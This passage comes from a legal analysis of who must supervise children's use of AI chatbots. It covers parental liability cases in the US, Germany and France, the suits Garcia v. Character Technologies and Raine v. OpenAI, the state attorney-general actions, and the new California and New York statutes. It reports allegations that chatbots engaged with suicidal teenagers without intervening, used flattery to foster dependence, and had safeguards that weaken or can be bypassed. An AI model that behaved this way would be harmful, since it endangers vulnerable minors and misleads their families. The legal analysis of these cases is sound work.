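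Most states still refuse claims for careless supervision, including some that have otherwise given up parental immunity. In *Nolasco v. Malcom* (2020), the Nebraska Supreme Court described a version of the immunity that bars claims for ordinary negligence in a parent's supervision and care but allows claims for "brutal, cruel, or inhuman treatment".

Washington's rule is firmer. In *Smelser v. Paul* (2017), a father was at home but not watching when his girlfriend drove her truck over his two-year-old son, Derrick, in the driveway. The jury put half the fault on the father, but the Washington Supreme Court held that he had no fault in law, because "it is not a tort to be a bad, or even neglectful, parent". It reasoned that parents need wide discretion in raising children and that judges should not second-guess them through damages claims. The driver therefore had to pay for all of Derrick's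 injuries. The same rule would hinder a company trying to shift blame to parents in Washington.

Johnson and Hargrove think American law has its priorities backwards. They found that a 2005 draft of the Restatement (Third) of Torts listed parent and child among the relationships that create a duty to protect outsiders from the child, but not among those that create a duty to protect the child. Schools owe that second duty partly because they stand in for parents, so Johnson and Hargrove argue that parents should owe at least as much. The draft's commentary left room for this by calling family members a "likely candidate" for addition to the second list.

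Their proposal focuses on parents who knowingly let a child drown, suffer sexual abuse or go without medical care, and it rests mainly on how blameworthy such parents are. A court that accepted their argument could hold a parent liable for reading a child's suicide note and doing nothing, without having to hold a parent liable for never having looked at the child's chatbot.

### Child-neglect law

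Every state has laws against child abuse and neglect, which the state enforces whether or not the child could sue. In a civil case, a court may remove the child from the home or order the family to accept help or supervision. A criminal case can end in punishment.

Criminal courts have been more willing than civil courts to punish parents for failing to act. Johnson and Hargrove cite cases against parents who left children with a known abuser or did not get them medical care. In one, Rhode Island's Supreme Court upheld a mother's conviction for involuntary manslaughter because she did not seek medical care for her son after her boyfriend severely beat him.

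In these cases the danger was grave, and the parent knew about it or could plainly see it. Failing to monitor a child's chatbot use falls far short of that, and a neglect case on that ground alone is hard to imagine. A parent who learns that a child plans suicide and does not seek help comes much closer, because a suicidal child needs medical care as urgently as an injured one. It should not matter whether the parent learned of the plan from a chatbot conversation or a teacher's telephone call.

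### Boston v. Athearn

The Georgia Court of Appeals' *Boston et al. v. Athearn et al* (2014) is a useful precedent for a child's misuse of AI, although it concerned a fake Facebook page. In May 2011 Dustin Athearn, aged 13, and a friend set out to make fun of a classmate, Alexandria Boston. Dustin opened an account in her name, using a computer his parents had given him and the family's internet connection. For the profile picture he used a "Fat Face" application to distort a photograph of her from school. The two added racist and graphically sexual posts and falsely claimed that Alexandria took illegal drugs and medication for mental illness. Within a day or two the page was connected to more than 70 other users.

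Alexandria recognized the photograph, and her parents went to the school principal. On May 10 Dustin and his friend confessed. The principal gave them two days of in-school suspension, called their parents and sent home a disciplinary form stating that Dustin had created a false Facebook page in another student's name and distributed "false, profane, and ethnically offensive information". His mother signed the form that day and discussed the incident with his father.

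The Athearns punished Dustin by forbidding him to see his friends after school for a week. They did not look at the page, find out who had seen it or tell him to delete it. It stayed up for 11 months, and people kept viewing it and posting on it. Facebook deactivated the account in April 2012, shortly after Alexandria's parents sued on her behalf.

The trial court ruled for Dustin's parents without a trial. On appeal, they argued that they had no reason to expect the prank and that the defamation had already happened when the school told them about it. Presiding Judge Ellington answered that they were still responsible for supervising Dustin's use of the computer after May 10. A libel can keep causing injury as new readers see it, so a jury could find that the parents' inaction had caused "some part" of Alexandria's injury. The ruling allowed the supervision claim to go to a jury without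 establishing that the parents had been careless.

Alexandria's parents also argued that the Athearns, as landowners, had to remove defamatory material from their property. They relied on a Restatement rule for people who knowingly leave such material on land or objects under their control. The Restatement's example is a tavern owner who finds a libel on the washroom wall and leaves it there for another hour. Ellington rejected this claim because nothing in the evidence suggested that the Athearns could take the page down themselves. Facebook had told the Bostons that only the user who opened the account could remove it. Owning the computer and paying for the connection did not give the Athearns control of the page.

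*Are Parents Liable For Their Children's Online Pranks*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, called this second ruling "wonky" because the parents could have made Dustin delete the page. But Ellington had set aside the parents' power over Dustin when he considered the landowner claim, because that power was the subject of the supervision claim. The two rulings are consistent if parents' duty extends only as far as their actual power. The Athearns could give orders to their son but not to Facebook. Similarly, parents usually cannot delete a conversation from an AI provider's servers, but they can take away a phone or tell the child to open the account in front of them.

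The post also noted that the court had not discussed Section 230, the federal law that protects people who provide access to online services from some claims over what others post. Goldman was not troubled that parents might lack that protection, though he thought the law should keep their liability narrow.

Many news reports treated the decision as a new duty for all parents. Techdirt's *Dangerous Rulings* (2014), for example, said that parents might be liable for what their children post on Facebook. In *Do Parents Have a Duty to Supervise*, the law professor Alberto Bernabe (2014) argued that such reports had misread the case, and that it does not create a general duty to supervise children's internet use or make parents liable for their children's conduct. The court applied established principles of tort law to a new situation.

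Ellington's opinion supports Bernabe because it relies on older Georgia cases about notice. In one, parents were not liable when their son had sex with an underage girl at home while they were at work, since they had no reason to suspect it. In another, a boy threw a butcher knife toward someone, and the fact that he had once thrown a pocket knife at a wall did not count against his parents. In a third, the parents of a five-year-old did have to face a jury because they knew he had already hurt someone with a golf club.

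Georgia courts make an exception for things that are dangerous in themselves. Parents who kept a loaded pistol where their 12-year-old could reach it had to face a jury even though there had been no earlier incident. A general chatbot seems more like the golf club, because most children use it harmlessly. An app made mainly to create nude pictures of real people is arguably more like the pistol. If a parent knowingly gave a child such an app, a court might not require any history of misuse.

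### Germany: the Morpheus decision

German parents start from a worse position than the Athearns because section 832 of the Civil Code creates a presumption against them. In *Morpheus* (2012), a file-sharing case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made that presumption easier for parents of well-behaved teenagers to rebut.

Four record companies sued a couple whose 13-year-old son shared music online from a computer his parents had given him for his twelfth birthday. Investigators found 1,147 audio files on offer through the family's connection. The companies claimed €200 for each of 15 recordings, a total of €3,000, plus €2,380.80 in legal costs. The parents replied that they had repeatedly discussed illegal downloading with their children and forbidden it. They had also installed a security program meant to block new software, and the father checked the computer every month.

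An appeal court in Cologne used these precautions against the parents. It inferred that the father's checks must have been inadequate because the icon of a file-sharing program was visible on the boy's desktop. The Federal Court of Justice reversed that decision, holding that parents of a normally developed 13-year-old who obeys their basic rules ordinarily do enough by explaining that file sharing is illegal and forbidding it. They need not monitor the child's internet use, inspect the computer or block access unless they have concrete signs that the child is disobeying. Because the parents had no duty to check the computer, the quality of the father's checks did not matter.

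The court gave two main reasons. First, section 1626 of the Civil Code requires parents to take account of a child's growing ability and need to act independently and responsibly, and routine checks without cause would conflict with that. Second, the court regarded illegal file sharing as much less dangerous to others than a child's misconduct in traffic or with fire.

This reasoning makes *Morpheus* hard to apply mechanically to AI. Parents may have to do more if the child is younger, has already broken the rules or could do more serious harm to others. They must also be able to prove that they gave the instruction. In a 2015 case, the same court held a mother liable for her 14-year-old daughter's file sharing because the mother could not show that she had forbidden it.

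### Germany: orders from the family courts

A family court in Bad Hersfeld has demanded far more of parents. In 2016 it ordered WhatsApp deleted in a case reported by the youth-protection organization AJS NRW (2016). Its better-known order, of May 15, 2017, came out of a dispute over a father's visits to his son. During the case the judges turned to how the mother supervised the boy's smartphone use, according to a newsletter by the law firm Luther (2017).

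klicksafe's *WhatsApp* reports that a court ordered a boy's mother to get consent from every contact in his address book or delete WhatsApp. The app sent the contacts' details to the company, and the court reasoned that the boy was committing a civil wrong against anyone who had not agreed to this. Those contacts could send him legal demands at his own expense. *Use of WhatsApp violating data privacy laws* (Jacobs and Schläfer, 2017) states that the mother also had to keep checking that all the contacts had consented. The boy was 11, below WhatsApp's minimum age of 13 at the time.

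The order does not directly contradict *Morpheus*. The record companies wanted damages for a past injury to themselves, whereas the family court was directing one mother to protect her son from a future legal risk. But the order is weak authority for parents in general, because it came from a lowest-level court and the danger that dozens of contacts would pursue an 11-year-old was remote. In 2018 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt was more restrained in a case about an eight-year-old. It held that a child's possession of a smartphone or computer does not by itself justify an order against the parents, and that there must be concrete signs of danger to that child.

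German family courts also consider children's media use when they decide how much time a child spends with each parent. In its *Beschluss v. 15.04.2024* (2024), the Bavarian family court AG Hof counted it against a father that heavy media use had continued after the youth office warned about it. The case then went to the appeal court in Bamberg. Separated parents may therefore have a practical reason to control a child's use of AI companions even when nobody could sue them for damages.

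### France: liability without carelessness

Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes parents who exercise parental authority liable for damage that their minor child causes to others. The Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled in 1997 that careful supervision is no defense. Parents can avoid liability only by proving an event beyond anyone's control or fault by the victim. The rule compensates victims reliably, and French families commonly insure against this liability. But the rule gives parents no guidance about how closely to supervise, and it does not help a child whom an AI companion has harmed.

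American states have laws that are similar but weaker. An early survey in the Michigan Law Review, *Torts*, described statutes in 14 states that made parents pay for their children's wrongs without proof that the parents had been careless. Most were meant to deal with vandalism. The statutes limited how much parents had to pay, and all except Louisiana's covered only intentional wrongs. Louisiana had modeled its law on those of civil-law countries such as France.

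### A nine-year-old with a companion app

Suppose a nine-year-old talks to an AI companion alone every evening and becomes distressed by what it writes. In Washington or Nebraska, the child could not recover damages from the parents for ordinary carelessness. In Arizona or California, a court could ask whether a reasonable parent would have let a nine-year-old use the app alone. The provider's minimum age would be relevant evidence, and a parent who had helped the child enter a false birth date would find it harder to show that they had acted reasonably.

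A German court would probably not accept that warning a nine-year-old was enough. *Morpheus* concerned a 13-year-old who could understand a rule and usually followed it, while a nine-year-old may not understand that an AI companion is a machine. But the presumption in section 832 does not cover injuries to the parents' own child, who would have to meet the harder test in section 1664. A family court could intervene earlier if there were concrete signs of danger.

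The legal risk to the parents is therefore small in both countries, even though a child of nine needs close supervision. A careful parent would try the app before allowing it, keep it out of the bedroom and read some of the conversations.

### A 16-year-old using a chatbot for homework

Parents of a 16-year-old who uses a chatbot for schoolwork, and who seems well, face little legal risk in the United States or Germany if they do not read the conversations, because nothing has put them on notice of a danger. The argument in *Morpheus* about growing independence is stronger at 16 than at 13, and constant checking might damage the trust that leads a teenager to report a problem. In Germany, the parents should still set rules about uses that could injure other people, and be able to prove that they did.

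The parents' position changes if they learn something new. If the teenager stops sleeping or withdraws from friends, a reasonable parent would ask about the chatbot as well as other possible causes. A court would still need evidence that the parents had noticed these changes and could have connected them with a danger.

### A parent who has seen one alarming message

Depending on its content, a single message can oblige a parent to find out more. Suppose a mother picks up her son's phone and reads that he wants to hurt a named classmate the next day. She knows who is in danger and when, and she can act at once, so she is in a similar position to the mother at the bank. If the message expresses only anger at school in general, *Lott* suggests that an American court might not find that she owed a duty to any particular victim. In Germany, either message could count as a concrete sign that instruction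 is no longer enough.

If the message is about suicide, section 316 does not apply, because the person in danger is her own son. In most states he could not sue her for failing to respond. But neglect law could apply, and her moral responsibility is obvious. She should ask him about it directly, stay with him if the danger seems immediate, and get professional help. She should also read the rest of the conversation if she can, but she need not do that before seeking help.

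*Boston* is a warning against a token response. The Athearns punished their son but never found out what he had written or whether it was still causing harm. A parent who takes away a phone for a week without looking into the message could make the same mistake.

### A child who makes sexual images of a classmate

A child who uses a chatbot to make sexual images of a classmate seriously injures someone outside the family, so the parents' legal risk is much greater. In the United States, they would probably not be liable for the first image if they had no reason to expect it. Once the school or the other family told them, *Boston* would support a claim that they had to act. They would need to stop their child from making or sending more images, find out who had received them and make the child withdraw any that could still be withdrawn. Every new viewer could add to the injury, as with the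 Facebook page. The parents should not copy or forward the images, even as evidence, because possessing or distributing sexual images of minors can be illegal. They should also take legal advice before deleting anything the police may need.

The landowner argument might also be stronger here than it was in *Boston*, because parents can control a file on a family computer, whereas the Athearns could not remove a page from Facebook. The Restatement's rule also covers objects as well as land. The classmate would still have to prove that the image was defamatory, for example because viewers took it to be real, and that the parents had knowingly left it where others could see it.

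In Germany the parents would have to rebut the presumption in section 832. Having told a 13-year-old not to share music illegally would not help the parents if they had never mentioned fake images of real people. A court might also require more than instruction, because the harm to the classmate is more serious than a record company's lost income. In France the classmate would not need to prove that the parents knew anything, and the parents could not defend themselves by showing that they had forbidden such images and checked the child's phone every night.

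## What AI providers owe minors under negligence and product law

A company that offers a chatbot to the public probably has to design it with reasonable care and warn users about dangers they would not expect. It is much less certain whether the company must also watch over a particular child and step in when that child is in danger. No American court appears to have held that it must. Lawyers for injured children have mostly avoided raising the question directly and have sued over design and warnings instead.

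### Three duties in one conversation

Suppose a 14-year-old girl talks to a chatbot every night for two months. At first she asks for help with homework, and later she confides that she feels hopeless. One night she writes that she has chosen a date to end her life. The chatbot replies sympathetically, and the conversation continues.

The provider's duty to design a reasonably safe product applies long before that night. The company should have tested how the chatbot responds to distressed teenagers over many weeks, and trained it not to encourage suicide or secrecy. In California, where many of the lawsuits are pending, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. This is strict liability, so the girl's family would not have to prove that the company was careless, as they would if they sued over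 the same design in negligence.

The duty to warn concerns what the girl and her parents know. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a danger few parents would guess. A warning leaves supervision to the parents, who can then decide whether she may keep using the chatbot.

The duty to watch and intervene is the only one of the three that is a duty of supervision, and it would begin when she names the date. The provider would have to notice her message and respond, for example by having an employee read the conversation, alerting a parent or calling the emergency services. It owes careful design and adequate warnings to all its users, but it would owe this duty to her in particular because of what she had written.

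If the provider had built no alert, the girl's family could call that a design defect. But if an employee ignored an alert about her, the design may be sound, and her family would have to rely on a special relationship or an undertaking instead.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued a detailed early ruling on AI providers' duties to minors. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months talking with characters on the company's app, Character.AI, mainly ones based on *Game of Thrones*. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before she heard any evidence, so she had to assume Garcia's allegations were true.

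On those allegations, Sewell's parents supervised him fairly closely. They noticed that he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit the basketball team. They took him to a therapist and later confiscated his phone. But they did not know that the app was causing his troubles, and the therapist, who did not know he was using it, blamed social media. Sewell found the phone five days after they took it and exchanged messages with a character moments before his death.

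Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the others proceed, including those for strict product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. Google remained a defendant because Garcia alleged that it had supplied part of the technology and had knowingly helped a company whose product was defective. Garcia relied on research by Google's own employees into the dangers of such models in general. That research could support a claim about design or warnings, but a duty to intervene would require knowledge about Sewell himself.

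The defendants argued that strict product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so a family usually cannot bring a product claim over a dangerous idea that a child got from a game or film. Conway therefore separated the app's content from its design. Garcia objected to the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, but she also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects like these. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

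This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot than to the ride-hailing app in one of Conway's precedents. In that case, Lyft's app allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone, and the app's content hardly mattered. A chatbot's design produces its words, so a company can recast almost any complaint about the design as one about words, and a family can recast a complaint about words as one about design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open after *Garcia*, which is fair in that Conway decided it on the allegations alone.

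Conway's ruling on duty matters most for supervision. Under Florida law, a person who otherwise has no duty to prevent someone's suicide can acquire one by taking custody and control of them. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody or control of Sewell, but argued that their control over the app was enough. Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for this, and quoted a Florida decision that a hospital's duty to a patient depends on confinement and on its ability to "supervise, monitor[,] and restrain" the patient. An AI provider can monitor and end a conversation, but it cannot restrain the child.

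Conway instead found a duty under Florida's rule that anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable risk of harm to others, and who can control that risk, must reduce it or see that others take sufficient precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers and released the app anyway. The duty that survived was the ordinary duty of a company that creates a danger, so Conway did not have to decide whether anyone should have been watching Sewell's conversations.

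The defendants also argued that Garcia's warning claim should fail because she had not alleged that she monitored Sewell's technology, used parental controls or read the warnings that came with software. Conway knew of no authority requiring a parent to plead a history of heeding warnings, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known the dangers. The argument could come up again at a trial, where a parent who never reads warnings may struggle to prove that another warning would have made a difference.

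The parties settled before trial. Other families can still cite Conway's order as an example of reasoning a court may adopt, but it does not bind courts in California. She also made no finding that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025, base their case on what OpenAI knew. Adam, like Emma, allegedly began by asking for help with homework. Fortune (2025) reported their allegation that he mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the allegations, ChatGPT still never ended the conversation and OpenAI never notified his parents. The parents contrast this with OpenAI's ability to make ChatGPT refuse requests that might infringe copyright.

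They also rely on a change in OpenAI's written guidelines for ChatGPT. In July 2022, the guidelines required it to refuse to discuss self-harm. Under the guidelines in place by May 2024, it "should not change or quit the conversation" but must not encourage self-harm, TIME reported. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, called the change an intentional decision to "prioritize engagement". A reasonable argument for the later guideline is that ending a conversation abruptly could leave a suicidal teenager more isolated, but this does not explain why nobody told his parents.

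OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025. Its main defenses, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, were these:

- *Causation.* Adam had shown serious risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts.
- *Misuse.* OpenAI's terms forbade anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbade everyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safeguards.
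- *Help offered.* ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.
- *Other people's failures.* The harm resulted partly from the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress".
- *Legal protection.* Section 230 barred the claims, and users had agreed to limits on OpenAI's liability.

The misuse defense looks weak if it depends on the use being unforeseeable. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to suggest a helpline to suicidal users, so it plainly expected that some users would be suicidal. A separate question about consent and contract is whether a term requiring parental consent passes any responsibility to parents who never saw it.

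The 100 prompts are evidence that OpenAI took some care, and they make it harder to portray ChatGPT as simply encouraging Adam. But each prompt also suggests that the system had detected signs of danger. After *Eisel*, a Maryland school counselor who gave a pupil a helpline number 100 times without ever calling the parents would find it hard to defend a lawsuit.

OpenAI blamed others for not responding, in effect arguing that the people around Adam were responsible for supervising him. Carrier Management (2025) reported that OpenAI's lawyers cited messages in which he wrote that he had reached out to people he trusted and they had ignored him. If that is true, those people may share the fault. But OpenAI had his conversations with the chatbot, and his parents say they did not. Edelson accused the company of trying to "find fault in everyone else".

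Neither account is complete enough to settle who is right. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

### The coordinated California cases

*Raine* is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, in which one judge manages related lawsuits from different California courts. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request on February 3 to coordinate twelve cases. OpenAI supported the request, while Adam's father opposed it. The state's Judicial Council agreed in March to coordinate an initial ten, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions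 Involving ChatGPT* (2026). More cases have followed, and some of the plaintiffs are adults or the families of adults.

Murphy paused all the cases until a judge took charge of the coordinated proceeding. The pause covered challenges to the complaints, which often give a court its first chance to rule on duty. Mondaq reported in early 2026 that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. No ruling on duty in the coordinated cases appears to have come out since.

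Even such a ruling might not answer the question about supervision, because of how the lawyers have framed their claims. In the memorandum asking for coordination, they argued that ChatGPT often fails to detect acute distress or respond to it properly, and listed this among "design-based harms". Adam's parents sued for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a later suit over the death of Alice Carrier, begins with the same four claims and adds three more, for unfair competition, wrongful death and the claims Alice could have brought herself. None is specifically for failing to supervise or intervene. A jury could therefore find ChatGPT defective without anyone deciding whether OpenAI had to supervise Adam.

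### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so it protects a social network from many claims over what its users post. A chatbot company's position is weaker because its own system composes the replies, and the statute treats anyone who helps create or develop content, even in part, as a provider of that content. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from users' prompts or from text that other people wrote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that the protection does not extend to text an AI system generates, but the Court has not decided the question. Conway did not discuss Section 230 in *Garcia*.

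Even companies that host other people's posts have lost some of these arguments. In California's coordinated social media cases, one of which has since gone to a jury verdict, the judge found that Section 230 did not bar several negligence theories, as she recalled in the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that a modeling website knew two men were using it to find victims and did not warn her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the site to remove or change users' posts. The court did not decide whether the site owed her a duty. By the same reasoning, Section 230 is less likely to bar a claim that a provider should have alerted a parent than a claim about what the chatbot wrote.

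The free-speech defense followed a similar pattern. Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive speech. The company compared its characters with video game characters and with people on social media, and courts have protected speech in both media. Conway asked how they were alike, and in particular whether a chatbot's output is expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI system. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

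The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Its concern has some force, since a company facing damages for a chatbot's words might suppress lawful conversations about suicide, including helpful ones. But the free-speech defense is much stronger against a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child than against one requiring the company to contact the child's parents.

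### The attorney-general suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They coordinated the suits, and the complaints share long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states emphasize, to varying degrees, what OpenAI told parents.

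The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and allege that some of its safeguards are easy to circumvent. They also allege that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion were meant to make users dependent, and that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. The states rely largely on consumer protection laws and want civil penalties, damages and orders requiring OpenAI to strengthen its protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

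*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter safeguards and parental controls. Those features may weaken the case for a court order, but they do not rebut allegations about what OpenAI told parents before introducing them.

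These suits avoid much of the difficulty of proving a duty. A state alleging deception generally has to show that a company misled consumers, not that it owed a duty to a particular child or caused that child's injury. Misleading safety claims can also affect supervision at home, because a mother who believes that a chatbot is safe for a 13-year-old has less reason to read the conversations or keep the laptop out of the bedroom. If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to build better alerts without holding that the company had a duty to supervise.

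The approach has already produced results against social media companies. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the eight states sued OpenAI (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit against OpenAI in June, so nine state courts may consider many of the same allegations and could reach different conclusions.

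### The case for a duty to intervene

In eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Adam's mother, Maria Raine, makes the simplest argument for a duty, saying of ChatGPT, "It knows that he's suicidal with a plan, and it doesn't do anything." In most cases about failing to protect a child, the parties dispute whether the adult noticed anything. Here the family alleges that OpenAI's software recorded the warning signs hundreds of times. If courts treat an automatic flag as notice to the company, a provider may have better notice than any parent or teacher.

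Notice alone does not create a duty, so supporters of a duty must also show a special relationship. The California Supreme Court described the usual signs of one in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018), a case about a student stabbed by a classmate in a chemistry laboratory. One party depends on the other for protection, and the other has more control over the means of providing it. The relationship has definite boundaries, which limit the duty to a particular group. The party with the duty often benefits from the relationship too.

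A child with an AI companion fits part of this description. Only the provider sees every message and can change the system's behavior immediately, and it may profit from the child's attachment. Children are also less able than adults to recognize that they need help. But a child who depends emotionally on a companion does not necessarily depend on the company for protection, and a service open to almost anyone has no obvious limit on who belongs to the group it might have to protect. A provider that offers special accounts to teenagers, and knows who holds them, comes closer to having a defined group in its care.

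Supporters also compare providers with therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could readily have identified. Campus police briefly detained the patient, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient seriously threatens someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality.

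*Tarasoff* fits the case of a pupil who tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a classmate better than it fits Adam's or Emma's. In *Bellah v. Greenspan* (1978), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient is a danger only to herself. A therapist still owes such a patient competent treatment, but that duty comes from a professional relationship, and a chatbot company does not agree to treat anyone. The analogy to a therapist is stronger if the company lets a character present itself to children as a licensed therapist, as Garcia alleged Character Technologies did.

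An undertaking may be a firmer basis. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that parents receive safety notifications about their teenagers through these controls. If the company carelessly fails to send one, parents who linked their accounts have a conventional claim that they relied on the service. Adam died before the controls existed, so his parents would have to base an undertaking on the flagging itself. That would be much harder, because apparently neither they nor Adam relied on it.

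### The case against a duty to intervene

Opponents can point out that *Garcia*, the ruling most favorable to families, did not support the argument that control of an app creates a special relationship. California law is no easier for families. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court held that a plaintiff alleging a failure to protect must first establish a special relationship or another recognized source of the duty. Arguing that the harm was foreseeable and the defendant blameworthy is not enough. The federal appeals court in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) likewise refused to impose a duty on a social networking site through which a man had met the dealer who sold him fatal drugs. However, a chatbot takes part in the conversation, while that site only connected people.

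The closest precedent against a duty may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Pastors at a Los Angeles church had counseled a suicidal 24-year-old man, and after his death his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a professional. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no such duty. It worried that liability would discourage counseling, and that people might not seek help if they feared their disclosures could lead to involuntary commitment. An AI companion resembles an informal counselor more than a psychiatrist, and a teenager who expects the company to tell their parents may not confide in it. But Nally was an adult who could seek treatment himself, and a court might well be less willing to leave that decision to a 13-year-old.

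Scale makes any duty harder to perform. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that more than 900 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when few users are in danger. For example, a provider might have a million teenage users, of whom 1,000 are at acute risk in a given week. If its detector catches 90 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve will concern a teenager at acute risk.

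A mistaken alert does far less harm than a missed suicide, and some wrongly flagged children may need help anyway. But false alarms may lead parents to stop taking alerts seriously, and an alert can expose a child to an abusive parent or reveal something the child had good reason to keep private. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes, but employees would then be reading children's most private conversations. A company that pays damages only for missed cases will have an incentive to report too much.

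OpenAI has contested a duty even where other people were in danger. It is asking a federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about a user whose messages its own systems had flagged 377 times.

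Providers have a practical way to intervene once someone identifies a danger, which is to suspend the user's account. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, saying that it had only just learned of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The case offers little guidance on damages because it involved an adult, a threat to someone else and a temporary order.

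The objections about scale and privacy are strongest against a duty to monitor every user for every sign of distress. They are weaker if the duty covers only users the provider knows are minors, and begins only when its own system has identified an acute danger. They are weakest where the provider has promised to alert parents, because the parents have agreed to the intrusion and the provider has chosen to offer the service. Courts could enforce that promise under the existing law of undertakings, without first deciding that every chatbot user has a special relationship with the provider.

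But a duty that depends on a promise leaves out the children who may need it most. A 12-year-old who opens an account alone under a false birth date has no linked parent, and the provider may not know whom to call. The rule also means that a company that offers no alerts risks less liability than one that offers them and makes a mistake. This is one reason for legislators to set minimum requirements by statute.

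## What statutes now require of AI providers

Since 2025, California and New York have each enacted two laws on AI companions, which settle some of what negligence law leaves uncertain. None of the four requires a provider to watch over a particular child as a school watches over a pupil, and only one provides for a message to a parent.

### Six kinds of duty

A legislature that wants to protect minors from an AI companion can require the provider to do any of the following:

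- tell users that they are talking to a machine
- follow a crisis protocol, a set procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- limit the features or behavior that minors encounter
- give parents tools to change a child's settings
- send a distress alert, a message to an adult when the system detects signs that a child may be in danger
- exclude minors altogether

These duties leave different amounts of work to the family. A provider can tell a child that its chatbot is a machine and show a helpline number without any adult finding out about the conversation. Parental tools and distress alerts involve an adult, but only if the provider knows who the parent is. Excluding minors would make supervision unnecessary if age checks always worked.

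| Duty | California, SB 243 (2026) | California, SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | New York, Article 47 (since November 2025) | New York, S. 9051-B (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that it is a machine | Yes | Yes, repeatedly | Yes, regularly | No separate notice, but the chatbot may not pose as human |
| Crisis protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the chatbot may not promote suicide or self-harm |
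| Limit features for minors | Sexual content only | Time, memory, notifications and 14 kinds of behavior | No | 12 kinds of feature |
| Parental tools | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alert parents | No | One of two options in an emergency | No | No |
| Exclude minors | No | No, but a provider may choose to | No | No |

### SB 243

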